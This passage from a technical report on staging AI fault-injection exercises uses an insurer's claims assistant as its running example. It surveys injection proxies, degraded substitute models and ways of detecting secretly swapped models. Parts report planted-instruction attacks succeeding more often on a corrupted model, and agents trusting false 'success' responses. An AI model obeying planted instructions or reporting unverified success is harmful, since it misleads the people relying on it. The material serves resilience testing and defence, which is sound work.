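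Some of the faults appeared only under certain conditions. The compiler bug depended partly on how many requests the computers handled together, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The lost-reasoning bug appeared only after an idle hour. If the insurer's software had the same bug, a handler who left the assistant idle for an hour over lunch would come back to worse responses than a colleague who kept using it.

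Anthropic lowered the effort setting deliberately, to shorten delays that made the program look frozen. It told users about the change and later called it "the wrong tradeoff". The change fits Avižienis and colleagues' category of deliberate faults without malice, which often result from a trade-off to keep performance acceptable. An exercise could use the same kind of fault, with a colleague in IT who has changed a setting for a good reason and sees no connection with the complaints.

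Anthropic's checks initially failed to reproduce the 2026 problems. Many employees were using builds that differed from the public one, and an unrelated change to the display hid the lost-reasoning bug in most sessions. Engineers found the 3% drop from the word limits only when they ran a broader set of evaluations. Evaluations had also missed the 2025 problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to the postmortem text that Willison quotes.

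Overlapping faults made diagnosis harder in both years. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that each of the 2025 bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. In 2026 only two of the faults, lower effort and lost reasoning, overlapped, from 26 March to 7 April. The word limits came six days after the previous fix, when users had reason to think the trouble was over.

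The published record may be incomplete. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that its postmortem had fully documented the technical causes of the Claude Code problems. But the postmortem does not address a user complaint, reported by InfoQ, that Claude Code hands work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than people expect and shows this only in its detailed logs.

### A fault specification for the insurer

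The control team could let software alter each route with a probability of one in twelve, but the total would vary, with a standard deviation of √(600 × 1/12 × 11/12), or about 6.8 routes. Under Gaikwad's companion draft, testers should discard any trial whose magnitude misses its target by more than 10%, which here means fewer than 45 or more than 55 altered routes. Random selection would produce such a total about four times in ten, so the team should choose the 50 claims beforehand.

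The full specification might read:

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Setting | A copy of the claims system, cut off from production, with 600 of last month's claims and twelve handlers |
| Type | Content failure: a valid but wrong route |
| Loud or silent | Silent. Every request returns a success code at normal speed |
| Injection point | The gateway, before the monitor reads the answer |
| Magnitude | 50 of 600 routes, which lowers the share of correct routes from 95% to about 87% |
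| Time course | Step at 13:00, held until 17:00, with 12 or 13 altered routes an hour |
| Handlers | All twelve, with four or five altered routes each |
| Claims | Mixed types. Two senior handlers agree on the right route for each claim, and the model gets it right in a trial run |
| Alteration | 25 routes change from "loss adjuster" to "pay at once" and 25 change the other way |
| Reference claims | Eight correct answers altered in each hourly run of 100 |
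| Left alone | Summaries, fraud referrals and all other routes |
| Supposed cause | One of the provider's twelve servers has a faulty update, and requests go to each server in turn |
| Other traces | The gateway log shows that server's label beside every altered answer |
| Enquiries | A controller plays the provider's support desk and reports no known incident |
| Remedies | Sorting by hand or switching to the second provider ends the fault; restarting the application does not |
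| Check | The control team counts altered routes at the gateway. Fewer than 45 or more than 55 by 17:00 and the run does not count, unless staff ended the fault themselves |
| Removal | One switch, held by the head of the control team, restores the original answers |

Several of these lines keep the exercise from being accidentally unfair. If the injector altered only the 50 chosen claims, the reference claims would keep their normal score and the monitor could not raise an alarm. Changing 25 routes in each direction keeps the number of "pay at once" decisions steady, so a simple count of routes will not reveal the fault. The injector leaves the summaries unchanged so that an attentive handler can notice a mismatch, such as a summary describing a collapsed ceiling above the route "pay at once".

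For the concentrated fault, the team would change 50 of the 60 burst-pipe routes from "loss adjuster" to "pay at once" and alter burst-pipe claims in the reference set at the same rate. The supposed cause would also have to change, because a faulty server would not affect only burst-pipe claims. Outdated claims rules in the insurer's instructions to the model would fit better. In that version, switching to the second provider would not end the fault, because the application would send the new model the same rules.

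## Proxies that delay, drop or corrupt model responses

The insurer's control team needs software that changes 50 routes for its exercise and leaves the rest alone, which an injection proxy can do. The proxy sits between an application and a model or tool, and can delay, drop or alter the responses. The application and the model need no changes, and the team can switch the proxy off at any moment.

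Most published experiments with such proxies tested software agents in laboratories, and none of those described here tested a staffed organisation. An agent is a program in which a model chooses its own next steps, calling tools and reading the results until it can answer. The experiments show how faulty responses affect these programs, but they can't show whether a person, such as a claims handler, would notice the faults.

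### How MCP-Injector works

Iannillo and colleagues built MCP-Injector, a proxy that works on traffic in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is a shared format for an agent's requests to a tool and the results or errors the tool returns. The proxy receives the agent's calls as if it were the tool, and contacts the real tool as if it were the agent.

Suppose the insurer's claims assistant looks up what a policy says about burst pipes. The call goes through four stages:

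1. Observe: the proxy reads the tool's name, the search terms and the context.
2. Decide: it picks a fault from a weighted list, or continues one that is already under way.
3. Act: to corrupt a result, it forwards the search to the real tool and changes what comes back. To fake an error or a hang, it need not contact the tool at all.
4. Record: it logs each fault it has injected.

It has six fault operators, plus a seventh setting that changes nothing:

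| Operator | What the proxy does | Example in the policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Minor mistake | Changes a character in about 8% of words | An excess of 250 becomes 260 |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about 35% of words with random ones | A third of the clause makes no sense |
| Invalid output | Returns the wrong type of data | A number arrives where the program expects text |
| Explicit error | Returns an error message | "Access denied" |
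| Delayed response | Waits 30 seconds | The right clause arrives late |
| Silent drop | Never responds | The search hangs |

Iannillo and colleagues chose these settings to keep the faults distinct. The connection times out after 60 seconds, so a 30-second delay does not turn into a hang. Replacing nearly every word would usually break the data format, making the output invalid rather than just incorrect. A silent drop often still leads to a reported error, because the application eventually stops waiting.

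Each fault can be permanent, transient or intermittent. An intermittent fault stays active for about four calls on average and affects each of those calls with a probability of at most 10%.

The proxy draws its random numbers from a seed, a starting value that the tester sets. The same seed and the same sequence of calls produce the same faults. But a model may call its tools in a different order on a second run, so the seed does not make a whole run repeatable. Twelve claims handlers would vary even more, which is another reason for the insurer to choose its 50 claims beforehand.

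### A fault mix taken from bug reports

To decide how often each fault should occur, Iannillo and colleagues collected public discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 open-source repositories of MCP tools. They filtered these to 57,240 threads and used GPT-4o to label each with its failure type and persistence, for about $800. Two researchers separately labelled a sample of 117 threads and agreed closely with each other.

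About three-quarters of the threads described no failure. Of the 13,824 with a usable label, 71% concerned explicit errors, 19% wrong or malformed results, and 10% delays or hangs. Permanent failures made up 91% of the total and transient ones less than 1%.

These shares reflect what people report, not how often tools fail. Someone whose search times out once will probably try again and forget about it, but a search that fails every time gives them a reason to write a report, and developers can reproduce the fault. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and call their mix a stress profile. They also compare it with 520 software faults from NASA space missions, of which 61% were reproducible, well below the 91% in their mix.

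The insurer has little reason to copy this mix of faults. Most of them would be error messages, which handlers would see at once, but the exercise is about routes that look normal.

### The 1,350 runs

The experiment used 25 tasks and two open-weight models from OpenAI, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each model ran in three agent frameworks, which are software that passes on the model's tool calls and handles errors. Each combination of task, model and framework ran three times without a proxy, three times with a proxy that changed nothing, and three times with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. Another model graded the answers out of ten.

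The idle proxy made no clear difference to the scores. With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23. Runs that crashed or timed out counted as zero, but they account for little of the fall, since the score still dropped by 57% among tasks that the agents finished both with and without faults.

The larger model had no detectable advantage. It kept about the same share of its normal score as the smaller one, and finished 91.1% of its faulted runs, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model. About half of that gap existed without faults, and the rest could be chance. When the larger model finished, its answers scored slightly higher. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect in either direction, although the paper's title says that scale "does not purchase fault tolerance". The two models also come from one family, and neither is close to the strongest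 models of late 2026.

### Dose

No fault fired in 55 of the 450 runs that were supposed to have faults. In 29 of them, the agent never called a tool, so the proxy had nothing to alter. In the other 26, the proxy had drawn an intermittent fault that never fired. Excluding these 55 runs raises the measured drop in score from 60% to 67%.

The dose of a fault is the share of requests it actually reached, not the share intended. Iannillo and colleagues use the word for the number of faults per run, but the purpose is the same. Without measuring the dose, a tester can mistake a fault that never reached the system for one that the system withstood. Iannillo's earlier *ChaosLLM* (2025) reports an example in which agents answered correctly in 15 of 45 runs with a hanging tool, but never called that tool in any of those 15 runs.

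The dose can also shift the mix of faults away from the configured weights. In the MCP-Injector profile, intermittent faults had 8% of the weight but made up only 0.3% of the faults that fired, while permanent incorrect output had 12.5% of the weight and made up 28.9%. Agents kept calling a tool that seemed to work, and each call added another fault.

The insurer intends a dose of 50 in 600, or 8.3%. Counting altered answers at the gateway confirms that the proxy worked, but an altered route tests a handler only if the handler opens the claim before 17:00. The control team should therefore also count the altered routes that handlers opened.

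Injected faults also need to be distinguishable from real ones. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that marks each injected fault in the trace, the step-by-step record of a run. MCP-Injector adds a similar tag to the response itself. At the insurer, these marks should go in a log that only the control team can read, because an engineer who found one would know that the fault was staged.

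### Altering the model's own answers

MCP-Injector and ChaosLLM change what tools return to a model, as does *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), which gave agents tasks such as booking travel while some of their tool calls failed. The fault in the insurer's exercise is in the model's own answer, so injecting it requires a proxy on the connection to the model.

AgentChaos, a tool released in 2026, intercepts responses from the model's API inside the program that requested them. Its six basic faults are errors, timeouts, empty answers, answers cut to 30% of their length, garbled characters and wrong formats. Each can affect either the text of an answer or a request to use a tool, and can occur once, always, at random or in a burst. These options, along with some special combinations, give 65 ready-made faults.

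The chaos-testing kit for Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, can alter both tool results and model answers. According to Strands Agents' *Chaos Testing*, it can replace an answer with a refusal or a blank, cut off structured data, insert invented citations, or add a confident claim of success. It never alters a model's request to use a tool, on the grounds that this would break the agent instead of testing its resilience. A malformed request would do that, but a well-formed request with the wrong policy number would not, and AgentChaos includes faults of this second kind.

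| Tool | What it alters | Experiment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Injector | Tool results | 1,350 runs, two models | Task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 |
| ChaosLLM | Tool results | 225 runs, three models | 24 of 45 runs with slightly wrong results ended in a different answer |
| ReliabilityBench | Tool results | 1,280 runs, two models | Faults lowered success by 7.5% for a simple agent and 10% for one that reviews its own mistakes |
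| AgentChaos | Model answers and tool requests | Five agent systems, four models | Up to about 50 percentage points fewer problems solved at the first attempt |
| Strands kit | Tool results and final model answers | None in the documentation | – |

The tasks, faults and scoring all differ, so these results can't be ranked against each other. ReliabilityBench's best-known figure, a fall from 96.9% to 88.1%, comes from rewording the tasks, not from injecting faults.

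The AgentChaos paper concludes that an agent's design, not the model, determines its robustness. It reports that the systems ranked in the same order with all four models, but its figures contradict this. MapCoder, which passes work from planner to coder to debugger, was the most vulnerable with every model, but the order of the other systems changed. MAD, a system in which models debate, was the second most vulnerable with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the least vulnerable with GPT-5.2.

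None of the 65 faults swaps one valid route for another. The closest is a "stale cache" fault, which repeats the previous response. At the insurer, it would give a handler the previous claim's summary along with its route, and most handlers would notice the wrong customer's name. The control team would have to write its own rule to swap only the route.

### Plausible errors get through

In ChaosLLM, Iannillo corrupted the tool results that agents received during simple tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill. When the result was obvious garbage, agents usually ignored the tool and worked out the answer themselves, and 37 of 45 runs ended correctly. When the result was only slightly off, 20 of 45 runs ended correctly.

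Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, found a similar gap with a wider range of faults. Their software records the responses of an agent's tools in a normal run, then replays them with a single one changed. Any difference in what the agent does should therefore come from that change. They put five agents through 120 scenarios each:

| Kind of fault | Examples | Scenarios passed, all agents |
|---|---|---|
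| Tool failure | Timeout, error message, refused permission | 184 of 200 |
| Silent data fault | Out-of-date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty result | 95 of 200 |
| Security fault | Hidden instructions, planted false claims | 184 of 200 |

Every agent performed worst on silent data faults. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure, labelled with its year. Three of the five agents presented that figure as current.

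Mazumder and Lia then tried remedies on the weakest agent. Automatic retries raised its success on timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10. Its success on out-of-date data stayed at 3 or 4 in 10 whatever they tried, since asking again returns the same old figure. They wrote the silent-data scenarios themselves and treat the result as a hypothesis.

Faults in messages between agents follow the same pattern. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, examined 8,335 failed runs with complete records of whether the system detected the fault. Overall, 20.7% of the failures were silent, but the share rose to 76.2% when a message arrived with part of its content missing. No failures were silent when the final handover of evidence never arrived, because the next agent had nothing to work with.

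The layout of the agents mattered more than the model. About 53% of faulted runs succeeded when evidence had a second path, compared with about 3% in two layouts without one. *MAS-FIRE* (2026) similarly reports that designs with feedback loops neutralised over 40% of the faults that caused straight-line designs to collapse. But in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the second path carried a copy of the evidence made before the fault was introduced. If the insurer's model produced a wrong route, a second path would deliver the same one.

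### Lost confirmations and repeated actions

Dropping a tool's response is riskier when the tool takes an action than when it only looks up information. Suppose the claims assistant could pay small claims itself. If a payment goes through but the proxy drops the confirmation, the assistant's retry may pay the customer twice.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested the effect of lost or delayed confirmations in an artificial system for alerts, tickets and cases, replaying actions that models had proposed earlier. Three simple set-ups repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. In the other 34, the target system rejected the repeat because the case had already progressed. A fuller set-up gave each action a fixed identity that the target could recognise, and it repeated no actions.

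When Xu kept the fixed identities but removed the step that checks the target after a failure, there were still no repeats, but the agent did not know the outcome in any observed trial. The full set-up had about a seventh of the simplest one's throughput. The 100 trials came from only 12 distinct cases, so they are better evidence of how the failure arises than of how common it is.

An exercise that drops confirmations needs a dummy payment system behind it. Otherwise the insurer could make real double payments.

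### Caches, streams, retries and crude fakes

Some gateways save answers and reuse them when the same request comes in again. A reused answer doesn't pass through a proxy between the gateway and the model, so the proxy can't alter it. This is a particular danger for the insurer, which plans to replay last month's claims. If the gateway answered a fifth of the requests from its cache, about ten of the 50 chosen routes would not be altered. That would leave 40, below the minimum of 45, and the run would not count. The cache may also save an altered answer and keep serving it after the exercise. The control team should turn the cache off, or empty it before and after the exercise.

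Streamed answers are harder to alter because many applications display each word as the model produces it. If a proxy has to read the whole answer before altering it, it must hold the words back, and the handler sees a blank screen until the full answer appears at once. If it lets the words through, it can't change those already displayed. Iannillo and colleagues left streaming out of their study. The insurer could have the model send the summary first and the route last, so that the proxy only needs to hold back the route.

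Automatic retries can hide faults that the application detects, such as dropped responses. Suppose the proxy drops each response with a probability of 20%, and the application tries up to four times. If the drops are independent, all four attempts fail for 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of claims. In an exercise with 600 claims, that is about one failed claim, even though the proxy drops around 150 responses. If the proxy instead picks 120 claims and drops every response for them, all 120 fail. Retries don't hide wrong routes, because the application receives a success code and doesn't retry.

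After enough errors, a gateway may fall back to a second provider, which ends the fault because a proxy on the connection to the first provider has no more traffic to alter. This is useful if the insurer wants to test the fallback, but it spoils an exercise meant for the staff. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, part of its guidance on agents, recommends fault-injection experiments at least monthly, with written criteria for when each fallback should take over.

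A fake error also has to arrive in the same form as a real one. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) kept the wording of error notes the same and changed only where they appeared in the conversation, and this affected whether models retried, corrected the call or gave up. In a sample log from AgentChaos, an injected server error appears as a line of text inside the model's answer. Software that retries when it receives a real error code might not react to that text.

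Finally, an alteration can be too crude to fool staff. If the proxy replaced a third of the words in a claim summary at random, handlers would report it within minutes. The insurer would learn that its staff recognise garbled text, but not how they treat a believable wrong route.

### When a wrong answer counts as a missed warning

An agent that acts on a false statement may have ignored evidence against it, or may never have seen any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to distinguish these cases. In one example, an agent asks an airline's system to change a reservation, and the fault injector blocks the change but returns "success". The agent can discover that the change wasn't made by looking up the reservation again.

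In 101 of 141 such runs, the agent treated the change as made:

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before it first relied on the change | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

The fault misled the agent in 72% of the runs, but only 17 of those runs, or 12% of the total, support the stronger claim that the agent went ahead despite having the evidence.

Whether an agent looked again depended on the model and on small details of the set-up. One model saw the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 of its runs, and another never saw it in 30 runs. In a separate comparison, He and colleagues kept the injected fault the same but removed a cue that prompted agents to look up the reservation. The number that looked it up fell from 61 to 18 of 115, and the number that relied on the false success rose from 76 to all 115.

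The same distinction matters in the insurer's exercise. If a handler accepts "pay at once" while the screen shows a summary of a collapsed ceiling, the handler has missed a warning. If the summary is behind a tab that the handler never opened, the insurer has learned about its screen design or workload. The control team can tell these cases apart only if it logs when each summary was visible and when the handler accepted the route.

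## Deliberately degraded substitute models

A degraded stand-in is a deliberately worse model, or a weakened version of the normal one, that temporarily replaces the normal model. In the insurer's exercise, the gateway would send some or all claims to the stand-in, and handlers would work from the routes and summaries it returned.

An injection proxy edits single responses, so the control team decides beforehand which 50 routes will be wrong. A stand-in model makes its own mistakes, and if it misreads a claim, the summary and the route can both be wrong in ways that match. Scripting such matching errors with a proxy would take a lot of work. But with a stand-in, nobody knows which answers are wrong until someone compares them with agreed routes.

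A fallback model takes over through the same gateway switch as a degraded substitute, but the insurer chooses it expecting it to work well. If the fallback turns out to misroute a fifth of claims, running on it for an afternoon is a fair rehearsal of what would follow an outage at the main provider.

### Seven ways to make one

| Method | Typical errors | Tuning | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller or older sibling | More mistakes, especially on hard claims | One fixed step per available model | Immediate, at the gateway |
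| Quantisation | At 4 bits, often more of the model's usual mistakes; at 2 bits, nonsense | A few very unequal steps | Immediate, if both copies are running |
| Less reasoning effort | Missed steps in complicated claims | A few levels | Next request |
| Truncated context | Missing facts | Fine, by page or document | Next request |
| Handicapping instruction | Confident mistakes, usually fewer than requested | Poor | Next request |
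| Fine-tuning on wrong answers | Wrong routes for one kind of claim | Moderate, with retraining and retesting each time | Immediate, at the gateway |
| Corrupted weights | Anything from no change to endless repetition | Hardly any | Reload the original weights |

The insurer rents its model, so it can switch to a sibling model, lower the effort setting, cut the context or add an instruction. Quantising or corrupting a model requires access to its weights, the billions of numbers set in training, so the insurer would need to run an open-weight model on its own computers. Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) requires either the weights or a provider that sells the service.

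Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16, and companies routinely use it to save memory. It is poorly suited to degrading a model deliberately, because one setting does too little damage and the next does too much. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested small models on factual questions. Accuracy fell gradually down to 4 bits, where the right answer usually remained among the model's top candidates. At 2 bits, accuracy fell to zero and the model produced common words such as "the". *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that newer quantisation methods might make this collapse less severe.

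Quantizing a model to 4 bits may not lower its overall score. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found no statistically significant loss of accuracy in four coding agents, although one of them went from solving problems on the first attempt to needing repeated attempts. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) explains that a score can hold steady while individual answers change because about as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

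Lower reasoning effort is a realistic fault, since Anthropic made this change to Claude Code in 2026. Its effect depends on the task. Sorting a simple claim may need so little reasoning that the lower setting changes nothing, so the control team should test the setting on old claims first.

Truncating the context can backfire. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, had one model take over a programming task from another, either with or without the record of its predecessor's work. They measured how much of the quality gap between the weaker and the stronger model each arrangement closed:

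| Who takes over | Model family | With the record | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, from a stronger one | Claude | 50% | 28% |
| Weaker model, from a stronger one | GPT | 79% | 53% |
| Stronger model, from a weaker one | Claude | 47% | 64% |
| Stronger model, from a weaker one | GPT | 36% | 84% |

Losing a record hurt performance if the record was good and helped if it was bad. Leaving out half of a customer's description should therefore worsen the insurer's routes, but cutting off a muddled earlier conversation might improve them.

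Instructing a model to make errors, such as "misroute one claim in five", is the easiest method of degrading it and one of the least dependable. The evidence comes from attempts to make models imitate school pupils. In *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026), three models answered algebra questions under seven methods of simulating weaker pupils, and scores stayed within 14 percentage points of the ceiling for every type of pupil. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that giving a model a numeric ability level had almost no effect. The model's alignment with the target was 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.73 to 0.77 after dedicated fine-tuning.

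Fine-tuning is therefore better for a narrow fault, such as sending burst-pipe claims straight to payment. It takes longer to prepare, and the training may also change how the model handles other kinds of claim, so the team has to test those too.

### Two flipped bits in 6,814 agent runs

Corrupting weights imitates a real hardware fault. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), Rubey, Coalson and colleagues picked one weight at random for each faulted run and flipped two of its bits. They chose two because the error correction in modern AI chips can repair a single flipped bit. The damage lasted for the whole run, while the agent's tools and other software worked normally. The study included 6,814 runs across 218 tasks from three benchmarks, and over 4,300 of those runs had a fault.

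On a benchmark of smart-home commands, the main model's accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%, but its average output grew 51%. The growth came mostly from "token storms", in which the model repeats a single word or word fragment until it reaches its length limit. Across the three benchmarks, runs with token storms accounted for 96% of the extra output.

A second benchmark gave agents several turns, so they had a chance to recover:

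| Model | Token storms | Recovered | Malformed tool calls | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3% | 0% | 11.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 0% | 61.4% | 25.9% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 4.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 3.3% |

The paper is inconsistent about whether the percentages for malformed calls refer to runs or to calls. Agents recovered when they saw that an intended change had not happened or when they compared a failed call with the tool's specification.

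In a few subtler faults, the model stayed fluent and produced valid actions but misread a number, changed a transaction without reason or escalated a problem to the wrong place. These are the errors the insurer wants for its exercise, but Rubey and colleagues don't say how often they occurred.

They do show that a corrupted model can be worth keeping. One fault had made an agent obey instructions planted by an attacker, and they ran the same damaged model on the whole benchmark. It completed 58% of tasks, slightly more than the 56% without the fault, but planted instructions succeeded 43% of the time instead of 31%. In tasks set in a workplace chat program, the success rate of planted instructions rose from 57% to 92%. A control team could likewise generate many corrupted copies, test each on old claims and save one that misroutes them believably. Most copies would probably be useless, either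 working normally or failing too obviously.

### Whether the stand-in fails like the real model

The main objection to stand-ins is that a weak model makes obvious mistakes, and staff who catch those may still miss the plausible mistakes a strong model with a fault makes.

In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models solved problems and then judged one another's solutions. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Across three subject areas, nearly all the checkers were likewise worse at catching stronger models' errors. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it, leaving fewer contradictions for the checker to catch.

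If claims handlers had the same detection rates, they would catch 34 of 50 wrong routes from the weak model but only eight or nine from the strong one. An exercise with the weak model would then make the insurer's defences look four times as good as they are. But these checkers were models that could read the full working. A claim's route is one of three options, so a weak model's route looks no different from a strong one's. Only the summary could reveal the error, so the gap in detection rates may be smaller at the insurer.

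One reply to the objection is that a weak model is sometimes the actual fault, as when a gateway silently serves a cheaper model or switches to a backup. A smaller model from the same family then reproduces the fault directly. Another reply is that strong models don't always fail in subtle ways. One of Anthropic's 2025 bugs put Thai characters into English answers, and token storms are hard to miss.

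The team could also degrade the normal model instead of choosing a weaker one. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of models in simulated customer service. On telecoms support, the 4-bit version of Gemma-4-31B called tools it didn't have 1,646 times, about 2.5 times as often as the 16-bit version, which did so 649 times. The mistakes were largely the same, as only 0.18% of the 4-bit version's bad calls named a tool that the 16-bit version had never wrongly called.

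The final score fell only slightly, from 66.7% to 65.4%, because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation. With a limit of two, the gap would have been 16.7 points. This is good evidence that a quantised copy can fail like its original, but the method is unreliable, because the error rate rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations of model and task that Jang and colleagues tested.

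A sibling from the same family might also share the normal model's weak spots, though the evidence is mixed:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they shared a developer or basic design, or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong.
- *Hidden Clones* (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between their patterns of right and wrong answers averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families.
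- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used rough numerical estimates and found no detectable difference. Errors correlated at about 0.65 between models in general, and models from the same family were not distinguishably closer.

The most dependable remedy is to screen the mistakes. The insurer could run the stand-in on the exercise claims a week early and have two senior handlers remove any absurdly wrong answers. A proxy would then replay the remaining mistakes during the exercise, and the control team would have a complete list of these errors, all of which a model really made. This works for stored claims but not for a chat assistant, because nobody can record answers to questions that staff have not yet asked.

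Matching the average error rate is not enough to make a stand-in realistic. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) tested a simple correction that changes each right answer to a wrong one with probability (a₀ − a*)/a₀, where a₀ is the normal accuracy and a* is the target. This produces the intended average, but the mistakes still don't resemble those of real pupils. Similarly, *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* found that one simple method matched its own method on error rate, and only a measure of where the errors fell distinguished them. The insurer should therefore compare the stand-in's mistakes with those from a past incident, by kind of claim and by how easily a senior handler spots them.

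### Whether anyone would notice the swap

Staff or monitors might detect the substitute model before they notice any wrong routes. Researchers have studied how to detect such swaps because a dishonest gateway can sell access to one model and serve a cheaper one.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit copies. Accuracy was between 49% and 52%, which is about chance. Earlier work with the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% for unrelated models and 80% for models of different sizes in the same series. Asking a model its name didn't help either, because it can be instructed to give a different name.

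Substitution is harder to detect when the degraded copy's answers are mixed with the genuine model's. Cai and colleagues also used a statistical test that compares a batch of answers with a reference batch. When the 8-bit copy supplied only 20% of the answers, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. The probabilities that a model assigns to its words make substitution easier to detect, but many providers don't disclose them, and the auditor needs a copy of the genuine model for comparison.

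Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, do better using text alone. Their method scores how surprising each answer would be coming from the advertised model, adjusts for differences in settings that affect the whole batch, and counts the answers that remain odd. They tried it in 16 set-ups with 200 requests each:

| Share of requests replaced | Lowest detection rate | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
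| 5% | 0% | 55% | 96% |
| 10% | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| 25% | 7% | 100% | 100% |

The zeros and the 7% come from one set-up, in which the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer and writing long answers. On 26 honest services, false alarms stayed below 7%. But in 79% to 99% of audits, the method also flagged a service that openly adds its own instructions to each request. The method needs the advertised model's weights, so the insurer couldn't use it to check a closed model.

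Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a model that takes over a conversation picks up its predecessor's style, which makes the new model harder to identify. A classifier identified DeepSeek in 97% of cases when DeepSeek wrote the whole conversation, but in only 72% when it took over from Claude Sonnet. For Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same maker as Sonnet, detection fell from 87% to 54%.

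Tian proposes sending the same conversation to the genuine model several times and checking whether the suspect reply stands out from the genuine ones. This method caught 81% of substitutions after four replies, with about 6% false alarms. Checking four replies from Sonnet cost about $0.45. In tests on open-weight models, the method caught about 35% of substitutions after eight replies when the substitute wrote only a random quarter of the later replies.

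All of these methods require an auditor who already suspects a swap, which an ordinary monitor of errors and delays would probably miss. They test which model wrote an answer, not whether the answer is right, so they could flag a good substitute and raise no alarm when the genuine model misroutes claims.

None of the studies tested whether people using the answers would notice a substitution. Claims handlers might spot a change in the length or layout of summaries, so the control team should make the stand-in follow the normal template. The team also has to decide whether the gateway's log will name a backup model, as it would after an ordinary switch, or still name the usual model, as it would in a secret substitution.

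### Sending a quarter of requests to the stand-in

A stand-in rarely has exactly the error rate that the team wants, but the team can mix its answers with the normal model's. Suppose the normal model misroutes 4% of claims, the stand-in misroutes 20%, and the target is 8%. If a share q of claims goes to the stand-in, the expected error rate e is:

e = (1 − q) × 4% + q × 20%

For e = 8%, q = (8 − 4)/(20 − 4) = 0.25. Of the 600 claims, 150 go to the stand-in, which misroutes about 30 of them. The normal model misroutes about 18 of the other 450, for a total of about 48, twice the usual 24.

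The actual total will vary, with a standard deviation of about 6.4, so on most afternoons it would fall between 35 and 61. Measuring the stand-in's error rate adds more uncertainty. If it gets 20 of 100 trial claims wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be from 12% to 28%, which would give the mixture an error rate between 6% and 10%. A trial with 400 claims narrows the mixture's range to between 7% and 9%.

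The team must also decide whether to choose the quarter by request or by user. Each of the twelve handlers has 50 claims. The stand-in could answer a random quarter of everyone's claims, or all the claims of three handlers:

| | By request | By user |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong routes in total | 48 | 48 |
| Expected wrong routes per handler | 4 for everyone | 10 for three handlers, 2 for the other nine |
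| Chance that some handler sees at least three wrong routes among ten closely examined claims | 39% | 71% |
| Chance that an hourly check of 100 reference claims finds ten or more errors | About 28% | Under 1% if the normal model answers it; almost 100% if the stand-in does |

Assigning the degraded model by user makes the fault easier for someone to notice but harder for the group to agree on. Three handlers get a bad route one time in five, while nine colleagues can honestly tell them that the system is working. The "sticky" routing in Anthropic's 2025 incident affected users unevenly in a similar way. The automatic check is almost certain either to catch the fault or to miss it, depending on which model answers the account that runs it.

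The choice also affects what the insurer can learn. Routing a random quarter of requests to the stand-in lets the team compare how each handler treats answers from the two models. If three handlers are assigned to the stand-in instead, the result depends heavily on who they are. If the most careful handler is among them, the insurer may conclude that its staff are more alert than they are.

For a chat assistant, the smallest unit the team switches between models should be a whole conversation. The mixing formula assumes that each model keeps its own error rate, which may not hold if one model continues another's conversation. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in every pairing, with one model writing the early replies and the other writing only the last. On a test of following accumulated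 instructions, the second model scored from about 8 percentage points worse to 13 points better than when it had written all the replies itself. The difference was statistically significant in a quarter of the pairings.

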